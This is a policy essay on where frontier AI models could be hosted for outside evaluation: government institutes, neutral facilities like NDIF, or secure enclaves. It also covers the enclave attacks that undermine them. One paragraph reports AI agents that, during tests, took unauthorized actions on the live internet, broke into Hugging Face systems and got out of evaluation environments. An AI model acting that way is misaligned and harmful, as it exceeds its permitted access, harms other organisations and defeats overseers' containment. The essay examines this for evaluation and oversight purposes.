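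In a 2019 study, NIST ran 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million images. Many wrongly matched photographs of different people more frequently when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100. NIST held the products of competing companies, kept its test material secret, and published findings that named the developers and were bad for many of them. These are most of the things an evaluator would want from a government host.

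The comparison with NIST's tests of face-matching programs has limits. NIST measured what the programs produced and did not study their internals. Each program could run on an ordinary processor, whereas a frontier model needs many specialized chips and serving software that its developer keeps changing. A thief would gain far more from a frontier model than from a face-matching program. Companies also have a commercial reason to take part in NIST's tests, because a high ranking helps them sell their programs.

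### When the government has a stake in the result

Governments buy AI, use it in war and espionage, and want their own industry to win. Those interests can conflict with a developer's, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

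Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and in August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

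A company in this position has reason to worry about handing over weights. Officials who are angry with it over a contract could use a bad evaluation as leverage. They could also use the copy in ways the company forbids, which the company would find harder to detect or stop than if it ran the model itself. The argument that the appeals court accepted adds to the worry, because officials who see a developer's continuing influence over its model as a danger have a motive other than evaluation for wanting a copy.

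Defenders of government hosting can answer that CAISI is separate from the Pentagon. A law could place the copy in a civilian institute, restrict it to evaluation and forbid its transfer to military or intelligence agencies. The developer is not neutral either, since it profits when its own model passes. Both points have merit, but the American framework does not separate testing from use in this way. The NSA decides which models the framework covers. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it also uses Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to assess how well the model can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that values a model's hacking abilities has little reason to press for their removal.

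Secrecy is another problem, because a government that examines a model need not tell anyone what it found. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He supported the NSA's role but asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible, since other researchers build on its work.

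That September, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of 28 organizations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the testing framework. The signatories accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but argue that the public should know the framework's standards and structure, and that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

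The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of the NSA's role. The agency both sets the standard for a covered model and judges whether a model meets it, so no one outside it has the position and expertise to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

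The same proposal partly answers the complaint that governments lack the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. The research centres already have technical staff, secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. But involving them would add time and cost. People who can study a frontier model's internals are also scarce, and institutes and research centres would have to compete for them with the companies whose models they examine.

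Institutes also make operating errors. The UK institute disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents in its own tests had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Developers have had similar accidents. Nextgov reports that an OpenAI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got out of evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. These accidents give little reason to prefer either host. They are also poor evidence of how well either would protect the weights from theft, because containing an agent during a test is a different task from keeping thieves out.

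Finally, one government's copy may lead others to ask for their own. If the US government held the weights of an American model, the UK and the EU could reasonably say that their citizens face the same risks. If all three held copies, the developer would have to keep each one updated, and a thief would have three more targets. An international body could hold a single copy instead, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, doubt that an international regulator is realistic in the near term. They suggest that national authorities, including safety institutes, accredit outside evaluators while governments work towards common rules for access and data sharing.

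Under such rules, one institute could hold the weights and admit colleagues from allied countries as guests. This might work well for tests of ordinary misbehaviour, where the guests have little to hide from their host. Classified tests would be much harder to host because British officials, for example, would have to run secret material on an American machine, and many governments would not agree to that even with a close ally.

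## The case for a neutral research facility

A developer profits when its model looks safe, and a government may want to use a model as well as test it. A neutral facility would have neither motive. It could also host models from several companies through one interface, so an evaluator could write a truth probe once and run it on each of them.

NDIF, the shared service for studying open-weight models, is the best test of the idea so far. A team at Northeastern University develops it with a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and it runs on Delta, an NSF-funded computing system at the University of Illinois. NDIF's record is evidence about whether outsiders can run such a service, but it doesn't tell us if a developer would trust one.

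### How an experiment reaches the model

Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch, a common toolkit for building neural networks. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". To test whether the model's layer-5 activation already encodes which building the sentence is about, a researcher can replace the layer-5 activation at the end of "Louvre" with the one at the end of "Colosseum" in a second prompt. Researchers call this activation patching.

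NNsight loads only an outline of the model on her laptop, with the layers and their sizes but no weights. She opens a block of code, supplies both prompts and writes two instructions. One copies the activation from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt, and the other marks the model's output with `.save()`. NNsight records the instructions as an "intervention graph", a network of operations and the values that pass between them, but does not run anything yet.

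The model's own computation is also a graph, C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the arrows that connect them. The researcher's changes form a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′), and two sets of arrows join it to the first:

- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into her operations.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry her results back into the model.

In the Louvre example, a getter reads the Colosseum activation after layer 5, and a setter writes it into the Louvre prompt before the next layer starts. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an activation from layer 20 cannot change layer 5 in the same pass.

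NNsight converts the intervention graph into JSON, a text format, and sends it to NDIF, where it waits in a queue for the right model. The server then interleaves the two graphs by running the model as far as layer 5, carrying out her instruction, and continuing with the changed activation. If the model is spread over several chips, the server gathers the pieces of the activation, applies the change and splits the result again. The model now outputs "Rome" instead of "Paris", which suggests that the activation she moved carries the information about the building.

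The server returns only the values she marks with `.save()`. If she saves the whole output, she downloads a score for each of about 128,000 tokens at every position in both prompts, which comes to several megabytes. She could instead have the server pick the most likely next token and save only that, which takes a few bytes. NNsight also lets her train a probe on the server and download it without the activations.

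The graph would also help a host with secret weights, because the server could check a list of known operations before running it. According to its documentation, NNsight now compiles the researcher's own Python code instead and runs it in a separate thread, which waits until the model reaches the layer she asked for. This makes experiments easier to write and debug, but ordinary code is harder to check. The Northeastern team pointed out that Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool for inspecting models, let researchers run arbitrary code, so they could not safely share one copy of a model. For the same reason, a neutral host of closed weights would have to run evaluators' code in a strong sandbox or return to something like the graph.

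### Many users on one loaded model

Most academic work on model internals uses weak models. The Northeastern team examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Better open-weight models existed, but running the largest ones takes more chips and engineering than most university groups have.

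On a university cluster, a researcher typically reserves machines and loads her own copy of the model. NDIF keeps one copy in memory and runs users' requests on it in turn. Each user's changes apply only to her request, so the next user gets the original model.

To measure the benefit, the team compared NDIF with a machine reserved for one researcher, which had four Nvidia H100 chips. Both ran activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, using Meta's OPT models, which come in many sizes. The times are in seconds.

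| Model size (parameters) | Set-up, own machine | Patching, own machine | Set-up, NDIF | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

NDIF saves the time needed to load the model, but patching took longer on NDIF at every model size, which the team attributes to communication with the server. For the largest model, NDIF saves about 23 seconds at the start but takes 0.85 seconds longer on each batch, so a researcher with her own machine would catch up after about 27 batches. For long experiments, NDIF's main advantage is that she doesn't need four H100s.

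The team also tested Petals, which spreads a model over many participants' computers and sends activations to users who want to change them. On private installations, the two systems processed ordinary text at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at patching because the activations never left the server. Keeping activations on the server also suits a host that wants to limit what leaves its facility.

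Sharing a model slows responses when many people use it at once. In a simulation with 1 to 100 simultaneous users, each requesting one layer's output from Llama 3.1 8B on a single chip, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. The prompts had at most 24 tokens, and an evaluator who needs gradients for thousands of long documents would delay other users far more. A facility with deadlines before a model's release would therefore probably have to reserve time for each evaluator. The team planned to let several users' requests run in the same batch.

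### Bau's proposal for closed models

NDIF's team considered closed models early on. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, David Bau (2024) argued that neither closed nor open release prepares society for unexpected problems, because independent scientists cannot study a closed model's internals and a developer cannot recall an open model. His example of an open model is the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose released weights people used to make sexual images of children. Like Shevlane, he wanted researchers to study a model's internals without receiving a copy, but he wanted them to do so on a shared service.

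Bau uses "neutrality" mainly to mean that the host has no reason to compete with its users or suppliers. A company that builds an application on someone else's model may not want to show its fine-tuning data to the developer, which could become a rival. The developer wants to protect its weights. A host that competes with neither could hold both the data and the weights, and Bau expected the NSF-funded service to play this role first.

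He wanted NDIF to join several providers into one network, or "fabric", rather than have one facility hold everything. Some providers would have special protections for closed weights, and some would act as disinterested third parties. Researchers would use the same interface with all of them. The NSF service would be a pilot for later commercial or regulatory versions, and its standards would eventually support safety audits.

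To prevent theft, Bau proposed capping how much data can leave the server and having users sign contracts that forbid them to extract weights. He argued that because researchers can do most of their work on the server, the host could set the cap so low that copying a very large model would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years, which a vigilant host would notice. The cap addresses theft through the interface, but not theft by an employee or intruder who reaches the machines, which would also worry a developer.

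### What NDIF and its European counterpart host

More than two years after the memo, NDIF's public pages list no closed model. In mid-2026 the home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, showed DeepSeek R1 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Another page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, adds several more, including the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. OpenAI is a leading developer of closed models, but it had already released the weights of gpt-oss-20B to everyone.

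The service is free. According to its home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and its online community has over 1,200 members. Both figures probably reflect use of the software more than the hosted service, since anyone can run NNsight on their own machine. The NSF-funded computers are open only to researchers and students with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. This restriction makes sense for a national research grant, but a host that wanted to serve evaluators from many countries would need different rules.

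Government evaluators have also looked for outside hosts. In March 2026, CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that NIST was looking for companies to run models for CAISI's evaluations. The notice was an inquiry into what companies could offer, not yet a contract, and it too covered only open-weight models.

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small European pilot of NDIF's design, which ran at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from 12 May to 25 June 2025. The organisers selected 16 of 29 applicants, from seven countries, and gave them free use of a server with eight Nvidia chips. The server ran three open-weight models, ranging in size from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further and that took up five of the chips.

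The server handled most requests, even when they rose above 700 in a day near the end. Models sometimes froze, and some crashed when spread over several chips. Users gave the service an average of 4.2 out of 5 for getting started and ease of use, but few sent feedback. The percentages Heithoff and colleagues report could come from as few as six respondents, so the ratings are weak evidence.

The pilot gives some support to Bau's idea of a network. The Ansbach team installed the system largely from NDIF's public guide, and its users worked with the same NNsight library as NDIF's users. But the team had trouble when it tried a partial installation on a supercomputer at another German university, because such machines run jobs for a fixed time and a shared model has to stay available. New hosts may therefore need dedicated machines, even at universities with plenty of computing power.

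Some users in Ansbach waited up to 30 minutes to receive activation data. They evidently needed large downloads, while Bau's egress limits are based on the assumption that researchers seldom do. The users also lacked built-in support on the server for dictionary learning, a method that trains a second network to split activations into recognizable features. A host of closed weights would have to provide more tools alongside the model before it could impose tight limits without crippling the research.

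After the pilot, the partner institutions agreed to keep the server running for selected users while the team looked for funding. The section on costs covers how such hosts pay for their machines.

### What a host of closed weights would need

Some of the obstacles are technical. NNsight shows every user the model's outline, including the number and size of its layers, which closed developers often keep secret. Users also work with a copy of the weights so that they can't damage the shared model. Reading that copy does no harm when the weights are open, but anyone hosting a closed model would have to prevent it. NNsight also only works with models that run in PyTorch. A company that uses other software would have to convert its model, and evaluators would need evidence that the converted version behaves like the original.

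NDIF would also need contracts with developers. At present it can take models from Hugging Face, where users accept the developer's licence before they get access. A closed developer would want to negotiate which versions it sends, who may use them and when the facility must delete them. The developer would probably not sign a contract that never let it recall its copy, but if it could do so at any time, evaluators would depend on it nearly as much as they do when they use its own servers. Both sides might accept a fixed term, with early recall only for something like a security breach.

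The facility would also have to show that it can keep the weights safe. A common security certificate such as ISO 27001 shows that an organization manages its risks systematically, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Delta is a research system that many academic projects share, so closed weights would need separate machines, controlled rooms and screened staff. For unreleased models, the EU Code's background checks would also require a university to let a company, or someone the company trusts, vet the university's staff.

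Thieves could steal the weights from even a well-protected facility, and the damage could exceed anything a university could pay. The contract could cap the university's liability, but then the developer would bear most of the loss from a theft it had little power to prevent. Insurance could cover part of the loss, although insurers have little experience pricing the theft of a frontier model. A government might have to promise to cover losses above a certain amount, which would give it a say in how the facility operates.

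The hardest requirement to meet may be a governing body that developers and evaluators both accept. Heithoff and colleagues plan to govern eDIF through user accounts, quotas, time slots and compliance with data-protection law. These rules would divide scarce chips among researchers with similar aims, but a facility that hosts closed models would have to settle disputes between parties who want opposite things.

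Suppose an evaluator looking for a hidden trigger asks for the raw activations from every layer for a million tokens, because she does not know where the trigger might be. The developer objects that a competitor could use the data to imitate the model. A neutral facility is of little use to her if the developer can veto the request, but if the facility can always overrule the developer, the company may not send its next model. A board could settle such disputes. It could include members chosen by each side and an independent chair, with technical staff to judge whether a smaller download would answer the same question. Bau's memo mentions contracts and technical safeguards but does not propose such a board.

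### Why would a developer send its weights?

The obvious objection is that no developer has a reason to use a neutral facility voluntarily. A developer can invite evaluators onto its own servers, as OpenAI has begun to do and Anthropic has promised. Using a neutral facility would mean giving up more control and running a greater risk of theft.

Bau's answer is commercial, since he expects application builders to invest more in a closed model if they can inspect and adjust it without showing their work to the developer. This incentive looks weak so far, because the leading closed developers have found plenty of customers without opening their models' internals.

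A better commercial reason might be credibility. Customers, insurers or governments may put more trust in a good result if the developer did not control the computer that produced it. Software companies already accept a similar arrangement, source-code escrow, to win contracts. A customer that depends on a program may insist that the seller deposit the code with a neutral agent, who releases it if the seller goes out of business. But an escrow agent mostly just stores the code, whereas a neutral AI facility would run the model and let outsiders experiment on it. Customers would have to value this outside testing enough to refuse to buy without it.

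The law could also change the developer's choice. If a measure like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill passed, a company required to share its weights might prefer a neutral facility to the Department of Energy. The European Commission could accept such a facility as a compromise between using the company's interface and obtaining its own copy of the model. Neutral hosting is most plausible as a less alarming way for developers to meet a legal duty, since without that duty they can keep their models in-house.

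Developers could test the arrangement at lower risk by starting with models they have withdrawn, which are worth less to a thief. Evaluators could use these models to improve their methods while the facility built up a security record. This would not help anyone judge an unreleased model.

The Northeastern team has also suggested a way to avoid the objection. In *NNsight and NDIF*, it encourages companies to build its design into their own products, which it considers technically feasible even if they keep their weights secret. That would give developer hosting the shared interface it lacks. It also seems the most likely way for NDIF's software to reach closed models soon, because developers would not have to send their weights anywhere.

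## The case for secure hardware that hides the model from its host

A developer has little reason to send its weights to a facility that could copy them, and an evaluator has little reason to send secret prompts to a developer that could train on them. Supporters of secure hardware want to remove both worries with an enclave in which only the developer can read the weights and only the evaluator can read the queries. It would then matter much less who owns the machine. A government institute could host a model without being able to put it to military use, and a developer could host a test without seeing the questions.

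*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says that most work on deeper access has focused on protecting developers, and argues that evaluators need privacy too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes wide academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but notes that people have built less of it than they could.

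### Keys inside the chip

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces an enclave's security to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, an attacker can imitate the chip and the check is worthless.

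Modern enclaves usually cover a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share a server with others. When the enclave starts, the processor generates a separate key for the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The processor uses this key to encrypt data on the way to memory and decrypt it on the way back.

AI models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), which need protection of their own. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that Nvidia's design encrypts all data passing between the main processor and the GPU. The weights and activations are unencrypted inside the GPU package, and the design relies on nobody being able to read them there. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs models in enclaves for customers.

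### Checking what the enclave runs

Encryption does not tell anyone which program is running. Suppose an evaluator wants to train her truth probe on a secret model, using the same 600 sentences as before. A dishonest host could start an enclave whose software forwards the sentences to the developer, and the encryption would work perfectly. Attestation is meant to prevent this, in five steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes it.
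2. **Report.** The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a public key that the enclave has just generated. Only that enclave can decrypt what others encrypt for the key.
3. **Reproducible builds.** A hash means little unless the evaluator knows which program it stands for. She, or someone she trusts, compiles the published source code and compares the result. This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file.
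4. **Verification.** She sends a random number that has to appear in the report, so the host cannot reuse an old one. She then checks the manufacturer's certificate, the firmware version and the hashes. The developer makes its own checks.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends her sentences, each over an encrypted connection to the enclave.

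Both parties may also want to hide some of their code. The developer's serving software can reveal the model's design, and the evaluator's scoring program can reveal what she is looking for. But neither wants to approve code it can't read, in case that code leaks its secrets. Trask and colleagues point out that secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. Each party can therefore hide parts of its program while the enclave confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The list does not stop a program from disguising weights as results, so the enclave would still need egress control.

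### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open-source model, as a stand-in for its own. The test data were five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The pilot showed that two organisations could jointly use an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, and it revealed which security features were still missing. Since both the model and the data were public, neither organisation had to trust the enclave with a secret.

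Google DeepMind (2026) announced a more serious test on 27 August. AVERI evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons made. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

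For the AILuminate test, Google streamed the weights into an enclave on its own cloud. The machine had one H100, and Intel's TDX enclave technology protected its main memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

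This is good evidence that a leading developer will put a closed model in an enclave for outsiders to test. It shows less about how much the developer would risk, because Flash Lite is a small model from an older Gemini family and Google never had to send its weights to anyone else's data centre.

The evaluators also had only black-box access, though with unusual privacy. They did not read activations or steer the model.

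They also could not fully check the software. Rewriting Flash Lite to use only open-source components was too big an engineering job for the project, so some of Google's code stayed hidden, without a guarantee that it used only approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because Google's private signing keys go into them. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

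These gaps weaken the main argument for trusting an enclave. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that took part in the pilot, argue that cheating would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude, and that a user who thinks this unlikely can rely on the result. But in the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom the evaluators were hiding their prompts, and it helped to vouch for the enclave. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position. A more independent test would have used another company's cloud, but Google would then have had to send Gemini's weights to a competitor.

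Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing, which was no longer the main bottleneck. The agreements and the review would probably take longer if evaluators also wanted to run tools inside the model.

### An interface for the internals

Enclaves make internals access harder in one respect. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that an enclave disables breakpoints, traces and other debugging features so that nobody can monitor or alter the program. An evaluator who wants to read and change activations has to monitor and alter the program, so her tools have to be part of the software that both parties measure and approve.

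*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes combining an enclave with a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which gives the evaluator signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. A governed egress pipeline limits how much anyone could extract through the results.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, describes a similar architecture in a white paper. The architecture's interface would let evaluators capture activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to the input. Many large models send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, called "experts", and evaluators could also see which ones the model uses.

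With this kind of interface, the evaluator could train her truth probe inside the enclave and take away only the scores. She could do the same on the developer's ordinary servers, but in the enclave the developer would not see her sentences, and she could check that nobody had altered the interface since both sides approved it.

The ICML design offers three deployment topologies, or ways of dividing the system among the parties. Each distributes trust differently, to get as many developers as possible to take part. The machine's location matters in any of them. If it is in the developer's building, the evaluator has to worry about tampering, and if it is in an institute, the developer does. If it is in a cloud company's data centre, both have to trust a third party.

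The ICML paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production but says the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested. It recommends a pilot facility with a limited scope.

### What it costs to read activations in an enclave

Pour Demain has since tried part of this on a large model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results from Pour Demain's technical brief. The test ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on Tinfoil's platform using eight Nvidia H200 chips. It read activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works with the serving program vLLM. The enclave slowed ordinary serving by 6.7% and serving with vllm-lens attached by 33.4%.

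The difference comes from how a processor controls a GPU. Producing one token takes hundreds of small GPU operations, and the processor has to start each one. To save time, vLLM normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens uses hooks, short pieces of Python that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and replaying a recording skips the hooks. The tool therefore has to turn recording off, so the processor again sends hundreds of instructions per token.

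In an enclave, the GPU's own calculations run at full speed, but every instruction has to cross the encrypted link between the processor and the GPU. On Nvidia's newer B300 chips, Verma and Drean found that issuing one instruction took 7.4 microseconds without the enclave and 26 with it. For a model that needs 1,000 instructions per token, that could add almost 19 milliseconds to each token.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings, in seconds, that appear to come from a different model:

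| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving, with recording | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38.3% |

Turning recording off accounts for nearly all of the extra slowdown, and the hooks add little. The percentages leave out a larger slowdown, because even without an enclave the set-up with vllm-lens takes about 3.5 times as long as ordinary serving. An evaluator would face that slowdown on any host if she used the same tool, so it is not an argument against enclaves in particular. vLLM might be able to turn recording off only for the layers she wants to read, which would reduce both slowdowns, but McCann-Sayles and Verma leave this for later work.

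Results for ordinary serving also vary widely. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss in the low single digits, in percentage terms, on correctly configured Nvidia B200 chips. On B300 chips, Verma and Drean found that the increase in delay between tokens ranged from about 1%, with serving software adapted to enclaves, to more than 100%, with unadapted software and few simultaneous requests. A lone evaluator sending a few prompts at a time could easily face the longer delays. Verma and Drean also found that training ran 18% to 32% slower, which matters to evaluators who want to fine-tune a model.

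Most evaluators could probably tolerate a slowdown of a third. Tests that take 15 working days without an enclave would take 20 with one, which would still fit within the EU Code's usual minimum. The delay would matter more just before a model's release.

### What the owner of the machine can do

The more serious doubts concern security, because whoever owns the machine can open it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build a small device that fits between a server's processor and a memory module. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt memory but do not check that it is up to date. The device makes the memory module discard a write and blocks the error signal, so the processor later reads the old value and decrypts it as usual.

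On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this trick to take control of the tables that record where protected data is stored. They could then launch a virtual machine running their own software and replace its measurement with that of a trusted program. The chip issued a valid attestation report for the trusted program, even though that program was not running. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator both rely on this report, so a host that forged it could get the developer to release the weights, and the evaluator to release her prompts, to a program that copied both.

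The attack needs physical access, but De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that enclaves are supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that someone could install the device in minutes and do the rest in software. They mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get that access. The need for physical access is even less of a safeguard here, because the host may be the party that the enclave is meant to keep out. TDX also protected the main memory in the Gemini pilot, although there is no sign that anyone tampered with that machine.

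Some attacks work without a device on the memory bus. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker in *Mior* (2026) controls the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), the start-up firmware and an added device such as a graphics card, which any AI server already has. Researchers at ETH Zurich could read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, and also forged attestation reports. Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

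AMD issued low-level fixes dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the complete firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to wait for their server maker's update. An evaluator can refuse to use a machine with old firmware, but that protects her only once a fix exists.

The connection to the enclave may be vulnerable as well. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a user can check a genuine enclave and still send her data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none of them prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta built to process WhatsApp messages privately. Trask and colleagues also tie the attestation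 to the connection, by putting the enclave's new public key in the attestation report, so their design deserves the same scrutiny.

GPUs also give off electromagnetic signals that vary with the numbers they process. *Kraken* (2026) uses measurements taken close to a chip to extract a neural network's weights, and explores whether a language model's weights leak at a greater distance. Encrypting memory does not prevent this, because the GPU has to decrypt the weights to use them. Nobody has yet shown that a host could copy a whole frontier model this way.

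### Chip makers and larger models

Everyone who uses an enclave has to trust the companies that make the chips. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) points out that attestation can show that the intended software is running on the intended hardware, but not that either is free of flaws or backdoors. Manufacturers have published some of the relevant code, including Intel's TDX module, but the lowest layers remain closed.

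Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so a host cannot install a special version to target one evaluator. This is a fair answer to worries about the host, but it does not help if a government forces the manufacturer to hand over its keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the European Commission might weigh that risk differently from CAISI.

Model size is another limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s to hold the weights and more memory to run. The GLM-5.1 test shows that eight chips in one machine can handle a large model, but that generation of Nvidia hardware does not encrypt the links between GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt them.

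A model spread over several machines would also need encrypted network connections, and both parties would have to verify every machine. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step, together with software that hides the model's architecture from the evaluator.

### The French agency's advice

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI takes the most sceptical official view in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), concluding that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks. It notes that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, and that both hardware attacks and weak cryptography have exposed secret keys. At the time, cloud customers could not check every layer of software in a confidential virtual machine, because the provider supplied the first layers and often did not let anyone review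 them.

ANSSI recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence because they make many attacks harder. It says that owners of dedicated hardware can already solve the attestation problem if they have enough expertise. But it advises anyone who thinks their host might be hostile to choose a different host or use their own machines in a controlled building.

This advice contradicts the strongest version of the case for secure hardware, in which the choice of host hardly matters, but it fits a weaker version well. An institute or neutral facility that both parties mostly trust could run enclaves on its own machines, which would make it much harder for one dishonest employee or a hacker in the network to copy the weights. Both parties could inspect the servers before sealing them and watch the room afterwards.

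Defenders of enclaves can also argue that ANSSI sets a high standard by comparing them with a computer the user controls, an option that an evaluator of a closed model does not have. Today she usually relies on a contract and the developer's promise not to keep her prompts, and she cannot check whether the developer honors either. To read prompts inside an enclave, the developer would have to tamper with its own hardware or firmware, which is harder to explain as an accident than a forgotten log file.

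That reply works better for queries than for weights. A company with a reputation to protect might never fit a device like DDRop to its own server. But a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of the host's technicians would be willing to, and it would want the weights far more than the queries.

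## How much of a model's internals an evaluator needs

Every arrangement is easier to run if evaluators need only a few kinds of signal. If log-probabilities and the activations from one layer were enough for most tests, a developer could provide both through a short list of approved operations, and an enclave could run the same small program for every evaluator. If evaluators have to run their own code on every layer, someone must decide which code to allow and check the output, and the choice of who does this matters much more.

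### Three simulated audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps an audit compared with more data or computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained a probe to carry out the whole audit. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it was trained on, and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

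| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, least to most | Prediction, logit, three hidden layers | Prediction, logit, three hidden layers | Reply text, log-probabilities, layers at six depths |
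| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | At least 100 and at most 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Each level of access includes the ones before it, and the hidden layers come in order from the output back towards the input.

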